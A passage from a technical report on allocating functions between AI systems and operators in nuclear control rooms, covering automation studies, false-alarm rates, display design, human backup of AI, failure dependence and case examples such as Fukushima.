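The slides cover two other experiments that bear on the dispute. One tested computerized procedures on a simulator at the French utility EDF. More automation made routine work more efficient but had no measurable effect on awareness, workload or the handling of failures. Judging from the statistics, the group appears to have been very small, perhaps only six participants. The slides describe them in one place as mostly engineers who worked alone, but a summary table calls them licensed operators. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about licensed crews.

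In the other experiment, at Halden in 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 percent power. It also did basic monitoring, and the crew stepped in when equipment failed. The researchers searched performance data, awareness scores, video and interviews for signs that operators had lost track of the plant. They marked 17 of 144 cases as probable out-of-the-loop events and asked experts to examine them. They did not find the drop in performance they had expected from so much automation. Of these studies, this one is closest to the job an AI monitor would do, but it had no condition with less automation for comparison.

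In an experiment in China on computerized emergency procedures, by contrast, a high level of automation lowered situation awareness, although it improved performance and reduced mental workload.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that the experiments in the meta-analysis relied mostly on students. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, only four of the 18 used other participants, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. In those four experiments, the effect of automation on normal performance ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Licensed operators build a detailed mental picture of the plant over years of training. Students who learn a task in a few hours have no such picture to fall back on, so operators might lose less than students when a machine takes over the monitoring.

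The NRC ran a research program that could separate the effects of experience from those of the task. In three large experiments, novices did common control room tasks, and then a fourth experiment tested formerly licensed operators on a full-scope simulator. Comparing novices and operators within one program is better than comparing a laboratory game with a nuclear simulator, because the game and the simulator differ in people, tasks and equipment all at once.

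The dispute also concerns what failed in the 2020 experiment. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argue in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that it tested the wrong kind of failure. The relief valve broke, but the procedure system that was helping the crew kept working. It is not surprising if more help with a broken valve does no harm, because the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the help itself disappears or gives wrong advice.

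The most important objection for AI monitoring is that an experiment doesn't test whether the crew can do without the AI if it includes only faults that the AI correctly reports. A crew might handle a stuck valve very well when the AI reports it and very badly when the AI doesn't report it.

Wickens and colleagues also question how the experiment measured awareness. Its questionnaire asked operators how important various plant measurements were, but a crew can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Operators also filled in the questionnaire at the end, when they may already have worked out what had gone wrong. The experiment didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show whether a benefit in normal work came with a loss after a failure.

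The experiment was also small, with only eight crews. In a simple comparison of two conditions, eight crews give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between conditions. Detecting a difference of half that standard deviation would take about 34 crews. A plant has few crews and needs them to run the reactor, so researchers would have to recruit from many plants.

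Jamieson and Skraaning have a good reply to part of this criticism. People who claim that automation lowers awareness in control rooms need to show it there, and they can't do so with experiments on students. Jamieson and Skraaning also tried to rank six realistic scenarios from a 1998 simulator experiment by degree of automation, counting automatic actions and how long they lasted, but they could produce almost any order by changing the formula.

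The evidence supports a trade-off in simple laboratory tasks, but for licensed nuclear crews it is too weak to confirm or rule out the effect. Designers should plan for the effect anyway, because better displays and extra practice cost little compared with what a missed fault could cost. The most helpful experiment would have an AI monitor miss a fault or name the wrong one. Researchers would need to question the crews while the fault is developing and compare them with crews that have no AI.

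### How false alarms change attention

Even a monitor that works as specified can draw attention away from the plant. Suppose one check in 1,000 contains a fault. The AI catches 99 percent of faults and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of normal checks. In 100,000 checks, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| No fault | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
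| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

The supplier can truthfully claim that the AI is right 99 percent of the time, yet only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are real, or about 9 percent. As with the once-a-minute monitor discussed earlier, false alarms outnumber real ones because faults are so rare. The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = *p* × *d* ÷ [*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*],

where *p* is the share of checks that contain a fault, *d* is the share of faults that the AI detects and *f* is the share of normal checks that cause a false alarm.

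Operators get about ten false alarms for every real one. If each false alarm takes four minutes to investigate, the crew spends about 40 minutes on false alarms for every fault it finds, and during that time it is not looking at the rest of the plant. Crews that get this many false alarms tend to answer alarms more slowly or silence them. If operators followed up only half the alarms, chosen at random, together they and the AI would find just under 50 percent of faults, even though the AI detects 99 percent.

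When the AI raises no alarm, the chance of a fault is only about 1 in 99,000, so operators have good reason to look elsewhere. But then nobody may be watching when the AI misses a fault. The figure also applies only to faults like those in the AI's tests. The lack of an alarm may be no evidence against a new kind of fault.

One way developers can reduce false alarms is to make the AI more selective, but the targets are demanding. For half of the alarms to be real, the AI could raise a false alarm on no more than about 1 in 1,000 normal checks. For 90 percent to be real, the limit is about 1 in 9,000. These figures assume that the AI still catches 99 percent of faults, which is unlikely if developers simply raise the alarm threshold.

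The other way is to confirm each alarm with a second, independent check. If the second check has the same error rates, it confirms 98 of the 99 real alarms and only 10 of the 999 false ones, so about 91 percent of the remaining alarms are real. However, one more fault in every 100 is missed. These figures don't hold if both checks use the same faulty sensor.

The probability that an alarm is real also depends on when it sounds. If faults were ten times as common just after maintenance, half of the same AI's alarms in that period would be real. A fixed confidence score would therefore mislead the crew.

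### What the display must show

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that displays showing what automation is doing had benefits when the automation controlled individual components. A third experiment did not reproduce these benefits for automation that carried out the steps of a procedure. They therefore advise caution in extending the transparency principle to automation that acts more like another member of the crew.

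Results from military research are also mixed. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed tests of a leading model for displays of this kind, which specifies what information a computer agent should display about its actions, reasons and predictions. Performance improved as the model predicted in some tests but not in others. One experiment reported small improvements in situation awareness, another found no effect on it, and three publications reported no results for it. Skraaning and colleagues also found that designers had interpreted the model differently, so displays supposedly at the same level showed different information.

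So designers can't assume that showing operators more information will help. They can still work out the minimum to show from what operators need to know about the plant and the AI. The table does this for an AI that monitors the water level in a steam generator.

| What the operator needs to know | What the display must show |
|---|---|
| What the plant is doing | Water level, feedwater flow and steam flow, with recent trends and limits, whether or not the AI has raised an alarm |
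| Why the AI raised an alarm | The values it expected, the values it received and other causes it can't rule out |
| How far to believe the alarm | How many recent alarms of the same kind were real |
| How much time is left | An estimate of when the level will reach the trip limit |
| Whether the AI can be relied on now | When it last received valid data, which sensors it is ignoring and whether the plant is inside its operating envelope |
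| What the AI will do next | Whether it will only warn the crew, suggest a procedure or move equipment |

For the stuck valve, a poor display would read "Feedwater anomaly, confidence 99 percent." A better one would show that the level is 47 percent and falling, that feedwater flow is 5 percent below steam flow, and that the reactor will trip in about nine minutes. It would list a stuck valve as the probable cause and a faulty flow meter as the alternative. The operator could then test the diagnosis, because a flow meter that reads low would not make the level fall.

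The plant's ordinary alarm at 45 percent would sound two minutes after the valve sticks. An AI warning that arrives later will only give the crew another message to read unless it adds something the alarm doesn't, such as the cause. Designers should therefore compare the AI's display with the existing alarms, not with a control room that has no alarms.

Operators must be able to see the plant measurements without going through the AI. If the AI decides which values appear on the screen and misses a fault, it may also leave out the readings that would reveal it. The fixed alarms should stay in service, and at least one display should take its data directly from the instruments. Separate equipment should also alert operators when the AI stops receiving valid data, since a failed program can leave its last reassuring message on the screen.

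More information also takes more time to read. Oxstrand and colleagues recommend controlling the level of detail and minimizing interruptions, while letting operators direct the automation and see how it processes information. A display could always show the plant's condition and the time remaining, with the reasons for an alarm one step away. Weak warnings could go to a list that the crew reviews at set times, if the review comes soon enough for the fault in question. An hourly review would be soon enough for a slow sensor drift but not for the stuck valve.

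Crews should test the display in a simulator before a plant relies on it. Some scenarios should include a correct alarm, some a false one and some a real fault that the AI misses. Researchers can freeze the simulator during each scenario and ask the crew what the plant is doing, what the AI is doing and what will happen next. They should also measure how long crews take to notice the missed fault, since operators may answer every question about the screen correctly and still not see that something is wrong. If crews with the AI notice the fault later than crews without it, the designers need to change the display or give some of the monitoring back to people. Researchers need separate tests to measure how quickly a crew can then take control and whether it still has the manual skill to do so.

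## Whether a human can back up the AI, and whether the plant needs one

When an AI system fails, the crew has to take over its job while the plant keeps running. Writing "operator" in the backup column of a worksheet doesn't show that anyone can do this. A person is a real backup only if four conditions hold when the AI fails:

- The person notices the failure.
- Enough time remains to correct it.
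- The person has the skill and working controls.
- Whatever made the AI fail doesn't make the person fail too.

If each condition held in 90 percent of failures, independently of the others, all four would hold in only about 66 percent.

A failed AI controller usually lets the water level move, which the operator can see, but a failed AI monitor gives no alert, just as a working one gives none when the plant is normal. In the earlier example of a stuck feedwater valve, the crew must learn of the fault within 4 minutes to prevent a trip. An operator who relies on the AI and checks the level only every 30 minutes would notice about 13 percent of such faults in time. The ordinary alarm at 45 percent sounds after 2 minutes, which would be soon enough for all of them. The operator can therefore back up the monitor only while that alarm stays in service.

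### Enough time to take over

The time available has to exceed the time the crew needs to detect the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, uses nearly the same steps. Engineers find the time available by modeling the fault and the plant's response. They find the time the crew needs by analyzing the task, simulating it or watching crews do it.

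The table applies the condition to two faults that an AI level controller fails to handle. The figures are illustrative and match those in the earlier examples.

| Step | One of two pumps stops | Feedwater valve sticks |
|---|---|---|
| Detect: the 45 percent alarm sounds | 20 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Diagnose | 30 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Decide | 15 seconds | 1 minute |
| Act, and wait for the plant to respond | 20 seconds | 2 minutes |
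| **Time required** | 85 seconds | 8 minutes |
| **Time available before the reactor trips** | 100 seconds | 10 minutes |

A typical crew prevents the trip in both cases, but crews vary. Suppose one crew in 20 takes more than twice as long as the typical crew to diagnose and decide, and the times follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. After a pump stops, the crew has 60 seconds to diagnose and decide, which typically takes 45, and about 25 percent of crews would be too late. With the stuck valve, the crew has 6 minutes for what typically takes 4, and about 17 percent would be too late. For only 1 percent to be too late, the time available would have to be about 2.7 times the typical time, or 2 minutes for the pump and nearly 11 for the valve.

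ONR expects a plant's owner to show that an operator action is both feasible and reliable enough. The NRC applies the same two tests to manual actions that operators take after a fire. Both takeovers in the table are feasible, but neither is reliable.

The calculation also assumes that the crew takes over only one job. *Requirements for effective function allocation*, a critical review, requires each agent to be able to handle all its functions together, including coordinating with other agents. An AI that controls the level in four steam generators could return all four to the operator at once. If the operator needs 45 seconds to think about each in turn, all four will take 3 minutes, but only 60 seconds are available.

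Takeover is also an open problem in other fields. Merat and Louw, writing about automated cars, say more knowledge is needed about what sustains a driver's ability to resume control and how to manage a failed transfer. Takeover times measured on roads can't fill in the table above, because a driver may have a few seconds to respond while a reactor crew may have a few minutes.

In both reactor examples, if the crew responds too late, the reactor trips and the plant loses electricity production, but no accident follows because the conventional protection system still works. The plant therefore relies on the operator to back up the AI for power production and on the protection system for safety. If designers gave the AI part of the protection system's job, they would need a different backup.

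### The 30-minute rule

Regulators in several countries tell designers not to count on operators at the start of an accident. ONR's principle is that safety systems should start automatically for fast faults, and that no human intervention should be necessary for approximately 30 minutes. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) uses the same period. The IAEA guidance that ONR quotes gives 30 minutes as a possible minimum for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions in the plant, where people have to reach the equipment first.

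The rule exists for three reasons. Power reactors are complex and can have many kinds of fault, so the crew needs time to work out which one it faces. ONR also regards automatic starting as normally more reliable than human action, especially early on. Finally, the rule makes designers provide enough equipment, such as a water tank large enough that nobody has to refill it during the first half hour.

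The 30 minutes is an assumption used in safety analysis, and people may well act sooner. Under the lognormal assumption used above, 30 minutes would be enough for 99 percent of crews if the typical crew needed about 11 minutes to diagnose and decide. Operators may start safety systems early, but under ONR's principles the design should prevent them from canceling a correct safety action.

The rule also has exceptions. WENRA allows a design to require earlier operator action if the designers justify it and crews regularly practice the procedure on a full-scope simulator. ONR applies the rule to design-basis faults, but for severe accidents and for probabilistic studies, which estimate how likely accidents are, analysts use their best estimate of how long people will take. For the US-APWR, Mitsubishi used the shorter 10-minute limit mentioned earlier.

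An AI system that starts emergency cooling couldn't satisfy the rule with an operator as its only backup, because the analysis can't include any operator action during the first 30 minutes. The plant would need a second automatic system, and the designers would have to show that it wouldn't fail along with the AI.

Regulators also measure the half hour from different moments. WENRA counts from the event that starts the accident, while ONR counts from when the operator becomes aware of the need for action. Suppose an AI controller compensates for a small leak for 20 minutes before any alarm sounds. Ten minutes of the half hour then remain by WENRA's count, but all 30 remain by ONR's. WENRA's starting point is safer for a plant with AI, because the plant loses water even before the operator knows about the leak.

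### Failing from the same cause

Two agents are independent if the failure of one doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. A safety case that multiplies the AI's failure rate by the operator's relies on their independence, even if that assumption is unstated.

The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a 1983 handbook method written for nuclear plants, is a standard way to calculate the effect of dependence between failures. It has five levels of dependence, with formulas for the probability that a person fails at a task after failing at the previous one. In the formulas, *k* is the probability of failing at the task on its own. The formulas were made for successive human actions, but the table uses them to illustrate an AI followed by an operator, each of which fails in 1 percent of cases on its own.

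| Dependence | Formula | Operator fails if the AI has failed | Both fail, per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19*k*) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 15 |
| High | (1 + *k*) ÷ 2 | 0.505 | About 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

Even low dependence makes a double failure six times as likely. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas are versions of one:

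probability that the second task fails = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *k*,

where *a* is the degree of dependence. It is 5 percent for low dependence, about 14 percent for moderate and 50 percent for high.

This form is easier to apply to an AI, because *a* can stand for the share of AI failures whose cause is certain to defeat the operator as well. Suppose 20 of every 100 AI failures come from a faulty sensor that also misleads the operator. Then *a* is 0.2, and an operator who would otherwise fail 1 percent of the time fails as a backup in about 21 percent of AI failures. Separating the shared causes reduces this rate much more than improving the operator does. Training that cut the operator's own error rate to 0.1 percent would only reduce it to about 20 percent, while a separate level sensor that exposed 15 of the 20 faults would reduce it to about 6 percent.

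#### Shared sensors

People find it hard to tell a faulty sensor from a fault in the plant itself. *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces* (O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi, 2010) describes an experiment in which four groups of 11 college students diagnosed process and sensor faults in a simulated pasteurizer. Three of the four groups diagnosed fewer than half of the faults correctly. The best group had a display that showed how the measurements related to each other, with a sensor for every quantity. The worst group had the same kind of display, but the computer calculated some of the values from the others.

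A tank with one pipe in and one pipe out shows why the calculated values did harm. If the level sensor drifts upward and the computer calculates the inflow from the level, the display shows more water entering the tank. The two readings agree, so the operator has no reason to doubt either. With a separate sensor on the inflow, the display would show the level rising while inflow and outflow stayed equal, which is impossible.

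Licensed operators know their plant far better than students know a pasteurizer, so these scores don't predict how a crew would perform. But experience may not protect against this error. O'Hara and colleagues point out that operators learn to "trust their instrumentation."

AI could make the problem worse, because some learned monitors estimate what a sensor should read. If the control room display replaces a missing reading with such an estimate, an operator who checks the AI against the display is partly checking the AI against itself. O'Hara and colleagues recommend that displays distinguish measured values from calculated ones. They also describe a method that compares the readings from simulated accidents with those from simulated sensor faults. Where an accident and a fault produce similar readings, an operator is most likely to be misled, and designers could use these pairs to find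 faults that would mislead the AI and the operator together.

#### Relying on the AI's diagnosis

Separate sensors don't help an operator who doesn't look at them. If the operator accepts the AI's diagnosis unchecked half the time, *a* is at least 0.5, which is high dependence in THERP. The operator may also look only for evidence that fits the diagnosis. After reading "stuck valve," a person tends to check the valve and not the flow meter.

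#### How good the numbers are

According to Yang and Park, the THERP handbook gave no documented basis for its weights and recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for over 40 years.

Yang and Park's own data come from student operators who raised a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 percent power. They used students because professionals rarely made errors on this simplified simulator. In eight example pairs of actions, the estimated dependence ranged from 20 to 100 percent, all above THERP's moderate level. But the counts are very small. In one of the two pairs estimated at 100 percent, the first action failed only once in 16 trials. In every listed pair, both actions failed together at least once, and pairs where that never happened would have given an estimate of zero. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary.

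Other specialists warn against assuming dependence too readily. *Assessing Dependency in SPAR-H* (2017), on a later method for estimating human error, advises analysts not to expect to apply dependence often, because overuse makes the estimates inaccurate. Whaley and Kelly (2012), in *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, want analysts to base any finding of dependence on a psychological explanation. This advice is sensible for two human actions that merely follow each other. But an AI and an operator have a specific common cause of error if they read the same sensor, or if the operator reads the AI's diagnosis before making their own. An analyst who claims that such a pair is independent should have to explain why.

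### Skill and working controls

An operator who notices the failure in time still has to do the job by hand, and people lose skills they don't use. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* reports that the papers it reviewed on keeping people in the loop favor allocations that change during operation, partly to prevent this loss. In one version, the machine returns work to an operator who has too little to do. This raises problems of timing and authority, but a plant can also just schedule manual practice.

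One way to keep operators in practice is periodic manual control, in which an operator turns off the automatic controller at a set time and holds the water level by hand. This gives practice on the real plant, but a mistake can trip the reactor. Doing it at low power reduces the consequences of a trip, but the water level behaves differently at low power, so the practice may not fully carry over to full power.

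The other way is simulator practice, where crews can fail safely and meet rare faults. But a simulator reproduces only the failures that someone has programmed. If the simulated AI always shuts down cleanly, the crew will learn to operate the valve but not to recognize when an AI is still running and wrong. Training staff could collect the AI's errors from testing and replay them in the simulator.

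How often crews need practice depends on how quickly the skill fades, which the plant can measure. Suppose the plant tests crews in the simulator after different intervals without manual control, and 98 percent hold the level after one month, 95 percent after three and 80 percent after six. If the requirement is 95 percent, crews need practice at least every three months. An annual session could satisfy a training schedule, but crews would fall short of the requirement for most of the year.

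The controls also have to keep working when the AI fails. If the operator moves the valve through the same computer that runs the AI, a crash can disable both the AI and the operator's control, so the operator needs a control with a separate connection to the valve. The operator also needs to see the valve's position before taking over, because an AI that has been compensating for a fault may hand over the valve when it is almost fully open, with little room left to add water.

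### The case for a plant that needs no backup

Because people are uncertain backups, designers can try to build a reactor that is safe whatever its operators do. *Human-System Interaction in NRC's Risk-Informed Framework for Advanced Reactors* (Green, Buchanan and D'Agostino, 2025) describes how the NRC would treat such a plant, which the agency calls a self-reliant-mitigation facility. The category belongs to Part 53, a licensing rule for any type of reactor. The NRC announced the final version of the rule on March 25, 2026, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026).

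The position depends on five premises, which correspond to the conditions in eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, the online text of the regulation:

1. The plant meets its safety criteria without relying on people to limit the effects of an accident.
2. A systematic risk assessment shows that this is true for all the events analyzed.
3. The functional requirements analysis and function allocation show that no function required for safety relies on credited human action, which means action that the safety analysis counts on.
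4. Credible human errors can't disable the safety features, and equipment failures don't credibly require anyone to operate them by hand. The errors include both failing to act and acting wrongly.
5. The plant has adequate defense in depth without important human actions.

If all five are true, the plant doesn't need a person to back up its AI for safety. An AI failure could still stop power production, but people could deal with it hours later.

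Most of these premises are about people doing nothing. They support the claim that the plant is safe without its operators, which is weaker than the claim that it is safe whatever they do. A reactor that can cool itself without operator action could still overheat if someone closed the wrong valve. Only the fourth premise rules this out, and only for errors that the analysts consider "credible".

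Green and colleagues list reasons why people still matter in such a plant even if the safety analysis doesn't rely on them, including backup functions, wrongly set equipment and inappropriate human actions. They also conclude that traditional allocation methods may not suit these plants, and call for new ways to assess how well a design withstands human error.

A mistake in the premises would be serious because the plant may rely on them to relax its staffing and operator requirements. Under the draft rule that Green and colleagues describe, it could use operators with a general license, drop medical fitness requirements, run with minimal staff and possibly operate remotely or autonomously. If the fourth premise were false, fewer people would be on site to notice, and they might have less training.

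### Maintenance errors and wrong interventions

People can disable passive cooling during maintenance, for example by leaving a valve closed. Such an error can go unnoticed for months because nobody uses the system until an accident.

Suppose a reactor has two passive cooling loops, and either one is enough. After maintenance, a technician leaves a loop's valve closed 1 time in 1,000. If the errors are independent, both loops are closed 1 time in a million. But if the same technician works on both loops on the same day with the same wrong drawing, THERP's formula for high dependence gives a 0.5 probability of the second error after the first. Both loops are then closed about 1 time in 2,000. THERP's formulas fit this case better than they fit an AI and an operator, because this case involves two successive human actions.

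This doesn't refute the position, since the regulation covers human errors in general and allows engineered protection against them. Designers could fit sensors that raise an alarm when a valve is in the wrong position, or use valves that can't stay closed during operation. The owner could also have different people maintain the loops in different weeks, but the design is supposed to work without human safeguards, and this one would make the plant depend on careful technicians instead of control room operators.

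Showing that a plant stays safe when operators intervene wrongly is harder than showing that it stays safe when they do nothing. At Three Mile Island, the emergency pumps were working correctly until operators throttled them, so testing the automation without human intervention would have missed the cause of the accident. A designer can prevent operators from stopping the pumps, as ONR's principle suggests. But pumps can also start on a false signal and overfill the system, and then someone has to be able to stop them. Blocking every human intervention therefore makes the plant more dependent on correct automatic signals.

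An inherent characteristic does better in this test. The reaction slows as the fuel gets hotter, and no one can switch that effect off, but the plant still needs a way to remove the remaining heat.

An AI with access to valves can intervene wrongly too. The regulation's fourth condition covers human errors and equipment failures, so analysts would presumably have to treat a wrong AI command as an equipment failure. They can't exclude particular commands by reading the rule the AI follows, so they should assume it may send any command its connections allow, including several at once. Limiting those connections is more convincing than arguing that a harmful command is unlikely.

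### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had isolation condensers, a cooling system that works without pumps. In each one, steam from the reactor flows through tubes in a tank of water, condenses and runs back to the reactor. The American Nuclear Society explains that the steam line is normally open and the return line closed. When the pressure gets too high, valves in the return line open and natural circulation starts. The tanks hold enough water for about eight hours, after which someone has to refill them.

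On March 11, 2011, an earthquake struck at 2:46 p.m. and the reactor shut down automatically. According to the IAEA timeline, both trains of the condenser came on at 2:52 p.m. Modern Power Systems reports that TEPCO, the plant's owner, concluded that the system worked adequately until the tsunami, although one train did not run again after its shutoff at 3:03 p.m.

The tsunami then flooded the electrical equipment, and Unit 1 lost both its alternating-current power and the direct current that ran its instruments and valve controls. The condenser itself needed no power, but its isolation valves were designed to shut when power failed. Closing them keeps a broken condenser pipe from releasing radioactive steam. In this accident the pipes were intact, but the logic designed to contain radioactivity still closed the valves, which stopped the condenser from removing heat.

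Investigators differ slightly on how far the valves closed. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that they closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work after that. TEPCO concluded that they did not close fully, because one tank had no leaks but was 65 percent full in October, down from a normal level of 80 percent. The tank level alone doesn't show when the water boiled off, so it is weak evidence of how much cooling continued. Neither account suggests that the condenser kept cooling the reactor as intended.

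The flood caused both the automatic system and its human backup, the operators, to fail. It undermined all four conditions for the backup, and skill alone couldn't make up for the missing instruments and controls. The operators lost the indications of valve positions. Hours passed before some direct current returned and lamps showed two valves closed, and the crew opened them at 6:18 p.m. TEPCO believed that other valves in the loop had partly shut when power was lost, so opening these two could restore little flow while the others stayed nearly closed.

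Supporters of self-reliant designs can fairly answer that this condenser would not have passed the NRC's test, because a loss of power left the plant needing people to reopen valves. The accident is evidence that passive cooling alone doesn't make a plant safe, but it doesn't rule out a plant that meets all five premises. Designers could make the valves open when power fails, for example, but they would then need another way to isolate a broken pipe during a blackout.

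The accident does weaken the second premise, which covers only the events that analysts have studied. A flood that they left out, or assumed would be lower than it was, can disable equipment that the analysis treats as independent. The eight-hour water supply also shows that "without human action" needs a time limit. A condenser that runs for eight hours before it needs refilling easily meets a 30-minute rule, but it doesn't make the plant independent of people for a day.

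A developer who wants to run a reactor with AI and no human backup could use a simulator to test whether the plant needs one. The test would run each accident four ways: with nobody acting, with people taking plausible wrong actions, with valves left in the wrong position after maintenance, and with the AI sending harmful commands. Each run should also include a loss of the power and instruments that the equipment shares. If the plant exceeds its safety limits in any run, the developer has to change the equipment, restrict what the AI can control, or provide a backup that meets the four conditions.

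## How roles change from startup to accident

A backup that works at full power may fail at low power, in an accident or when a sensor breaks. Designers therefore have to allocate each function separately for each plant state. The time available, the crew's workload, the quality of the readings and the equipment in service all change from one state to another, and the plant may move in or out of an AI system's operating envelope. Dickerson expects allocations to depend more on context as machines become able to do work that once needed people. This section covers allocations that designers fix in advance, not changes made during operation in response to workload or the AI's confidence.

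### Steam generator level at low power

For decades, operators at many pressurized water reactors controlled the steam generator level by hand during startup and switched to automatic control at around 15 or 20 percent power. They did so mainly because the level first moves in the wrong direction when feedwater flow changes.

At low power the feedwater is cool, because the heaters that warm it use steam from the turbine. When an operator adds more feedwater, some bubbles in the boiling water collapse. The mixture takes up less space, so the level falls even though the steam generator holds more water. Engineers call this "shrink". The opposite effect, "swell", is the misleading rise in level described earlier, which happens when the turbine draws more steam.

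Suppose an operator increases the feedwater flow by 10 kilograms per second. With the figures used earlier, where 15 tonnes of water make up 25 percent of the instrument's range, the extra water alone would raise the level by 1 percentage point a minute. Suppose also that shrink lowers it by 2 points, mostly in the first minute. The change in level after *t* seconds is then

*t* ÷ 60 − 2 × (1 − e^(−*t*/30)) percentage points.

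| Time after the increase | Effect of the added water | Effect of shrink | Change in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | +0.5 | −1.3 | −0.8 |
| 1 minute | +1.0 | −1.7 | −0.7 |
| 2 minutes | +2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| 4 minutes | +4.0 | −2.0 | +2.0 |

For two minutes after the operator adds water, the level is lower than before. An operator who reacts by adding more makes the level fall further, and too much water is coming in when the shrink ends. After three such increases, the level would climb by 3 points a minute. A skilled operator makes one small change and waits.

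At full power, shrink is smaller and passes in seconds, and the controller can also compare the feedwater and steam flows. Those flow readings are inaccurate at low power because most flow meters measure a pressure difference that varies with the square of the flow. At 10 percent flow, the difference is only 1 percent of its full-flow value. An error equal to 0.5 percent of the full-flow difference therefore shifts the reading by about 0.25 percent at full flow, but by 22 percent at 10 percent flow.

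People got this job because the automation of the time did it badly, and they did not necessarily do it well themselves. Many plants have since installed digital controllers that also work at low power, and a learned controller would have to do better than those. It would also have little training data. A plant that starts up twice in 18 months and spends a day at low power each time produces two days of low-power data out of about 550. A simulator can provide more, but only if it reproduces shrink and swell accurately.

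### One function in seven conditions

The table shows one possible allocation for keeping enough water in the steam generators, in a plant that has a learned controller for the feedwater valve, an AI diagnosis tool and a conventional controller. Instruments can fail in any plant state, so the last row overrides the others.

| Condition | AI's role | Operator's role | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | Advises, by predicting the level a few minutes ahead | Primary, or monitor of a conventional low-power controller | Shrink and swell, poor flow readings and little training data |
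| Full power | Primary for small valve movements within fixed limits | Monitor, with regular manual practice | Steady conditions, good readings and years of data |
| Load changes | Primary if the change is no faster than its developers tested | Sets the target power and the rate of change, and monitors | Swell misleads a controller more when steam flow changes quickly |
| Disturbance, such as a lost pump | Gives up the valve and suggests a cause | Monitors the conventional controller and follows the abnormal procedure | The plant has left the AI's envelope, and 100 seconds are too few for a reliable manual takeover |
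| Accident | Diagnoses, and prepares actions for approval | Primary for decisions, while the protection system starts the emergency pumps | Almost no real data, and a wrong isolation removes a cooling path |
| Shutdown | Monitors the system that has taken over heat removal | Primary | More time, but less equipment in service |
| Failed instruments | Has no control, and points out readings that conflict | Primary, using independent readings | The same bad reading could mislead both |

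The AI has the most control at full power, where mistakes are easiest to correct and developers have the most evidence that it works. The crew might want more help in an accident, but that is when the evidence is weakest. A compromise is to give the AI a larger role in diagnosis and a smaller one in control.

A reactor can be hard to monitor during shutdown, even though little heat remains and changes are slow. Maintenance crews take pumps and sensors out of service, and limits set for full power may no longer give a useful warning. A monitor trained on full-power data could classify a normal shutdown as a series of faults, or miss a slow loss of cooling. It needs a list of the equipment in service, which someone has to keep accurate.

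### A tube rupture, minute by minute

A steam generator contains thousands of thin tubes. Reactor water flows through them at a much higher pressure than the boiling water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam side, whose pipes lead out of the containment. The crew has to find the damaged steam generator, isolate it, and cool and depressurize the reactor until the leak stops. If the damaged generator fills with water before then, a relief valve can open and release radioactive material.

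*International HRA Empirical Study* (Lois, Dang and colleagues, 2009) measured how long this takes. Human reliability analysis (HRA) estimates the probability of human error. To check such estimates against real behavior, the study had 14 crews from a working plant handle two versions of the accident on the Halden simulator.

In the plain version, radiation alarms sounded almost at once. In the masked version, a large steam pipe broke at nearly the same moment as the tube. The valves in the main steam lines closed automatically, and the researchers disabled the remaining radiation readings on the steam side. The clearest remaining sign of the broken tube was a rising water level in only one steam generator.

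The table combines these results with those in the study's second volume, also from the NRC. Isolation times are medians, and the other times are averages or typical values.

| Event | Minutes after the rupture, plain version | Minutes after the rupture, masked version |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor trip | 1 to 3, by hand | Almost immediately, automatic |
| Crew starts the tube rupture procedure | 10 | About 21 |
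| Damaged steam generator isolated | 15 | 26 |
| Crew reaches the cooldown step | 17 | 28 |
| Crew reaches the depressurization step | 28 | 37 |
| Crew stops emergency injection | 37 | Not compared |

The plain rupture was too small to trip the reactor at once, so the crews usually tripped it by hand. If they hadn't, the protection system would have tripped it later. In the masked version, the broken steam pipe caused an automatic trip. Whether the crew or the protection system tripped the reactor therefore depended on what else had failed.

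**Diagnosis.** The emergency procedure starts with checks of the reactor and its safety systems. At step 19, crews check for radiation from the steam generators. In the plain version, all 14 crews went from this step to the tube rupture procedure, on average 7 minutes after starting the emergency procedure. In the masked version, reaching the tube rupture procedure took almost 21 minutes. Lois and colleagues found that few crews, if any, considered that the closed steam valves kept radiation from reaching the detectors. Most crews eventually relied on their own knowledge of what the rising level meant.

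The crews needed about 5 minutes for isolation in the plain version and 6 in the masked one. The procedure combines eight actions in one step, some for the control room and some for workers out in the plant, and several crews missed one of the actions.

Crews cool the reactor by releasing steam from the healthy steam generators, either to the condenser or through relief valves to the air. In the plain version, four crews fully opened the path to the condenser while the pressure difference between the reactor and the steam generators was large, which triggered an automatic closure of the steam lines. Three of them lost time working out what had happened, and one took 15 minutes and 10 seconds, just over the 15-minute limit. In the masked version, the steam lines were already closed, so the crews had only the relief valves. This made the task simpler because they couldn't make the same mistake,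 and no crew exceeded the limit.

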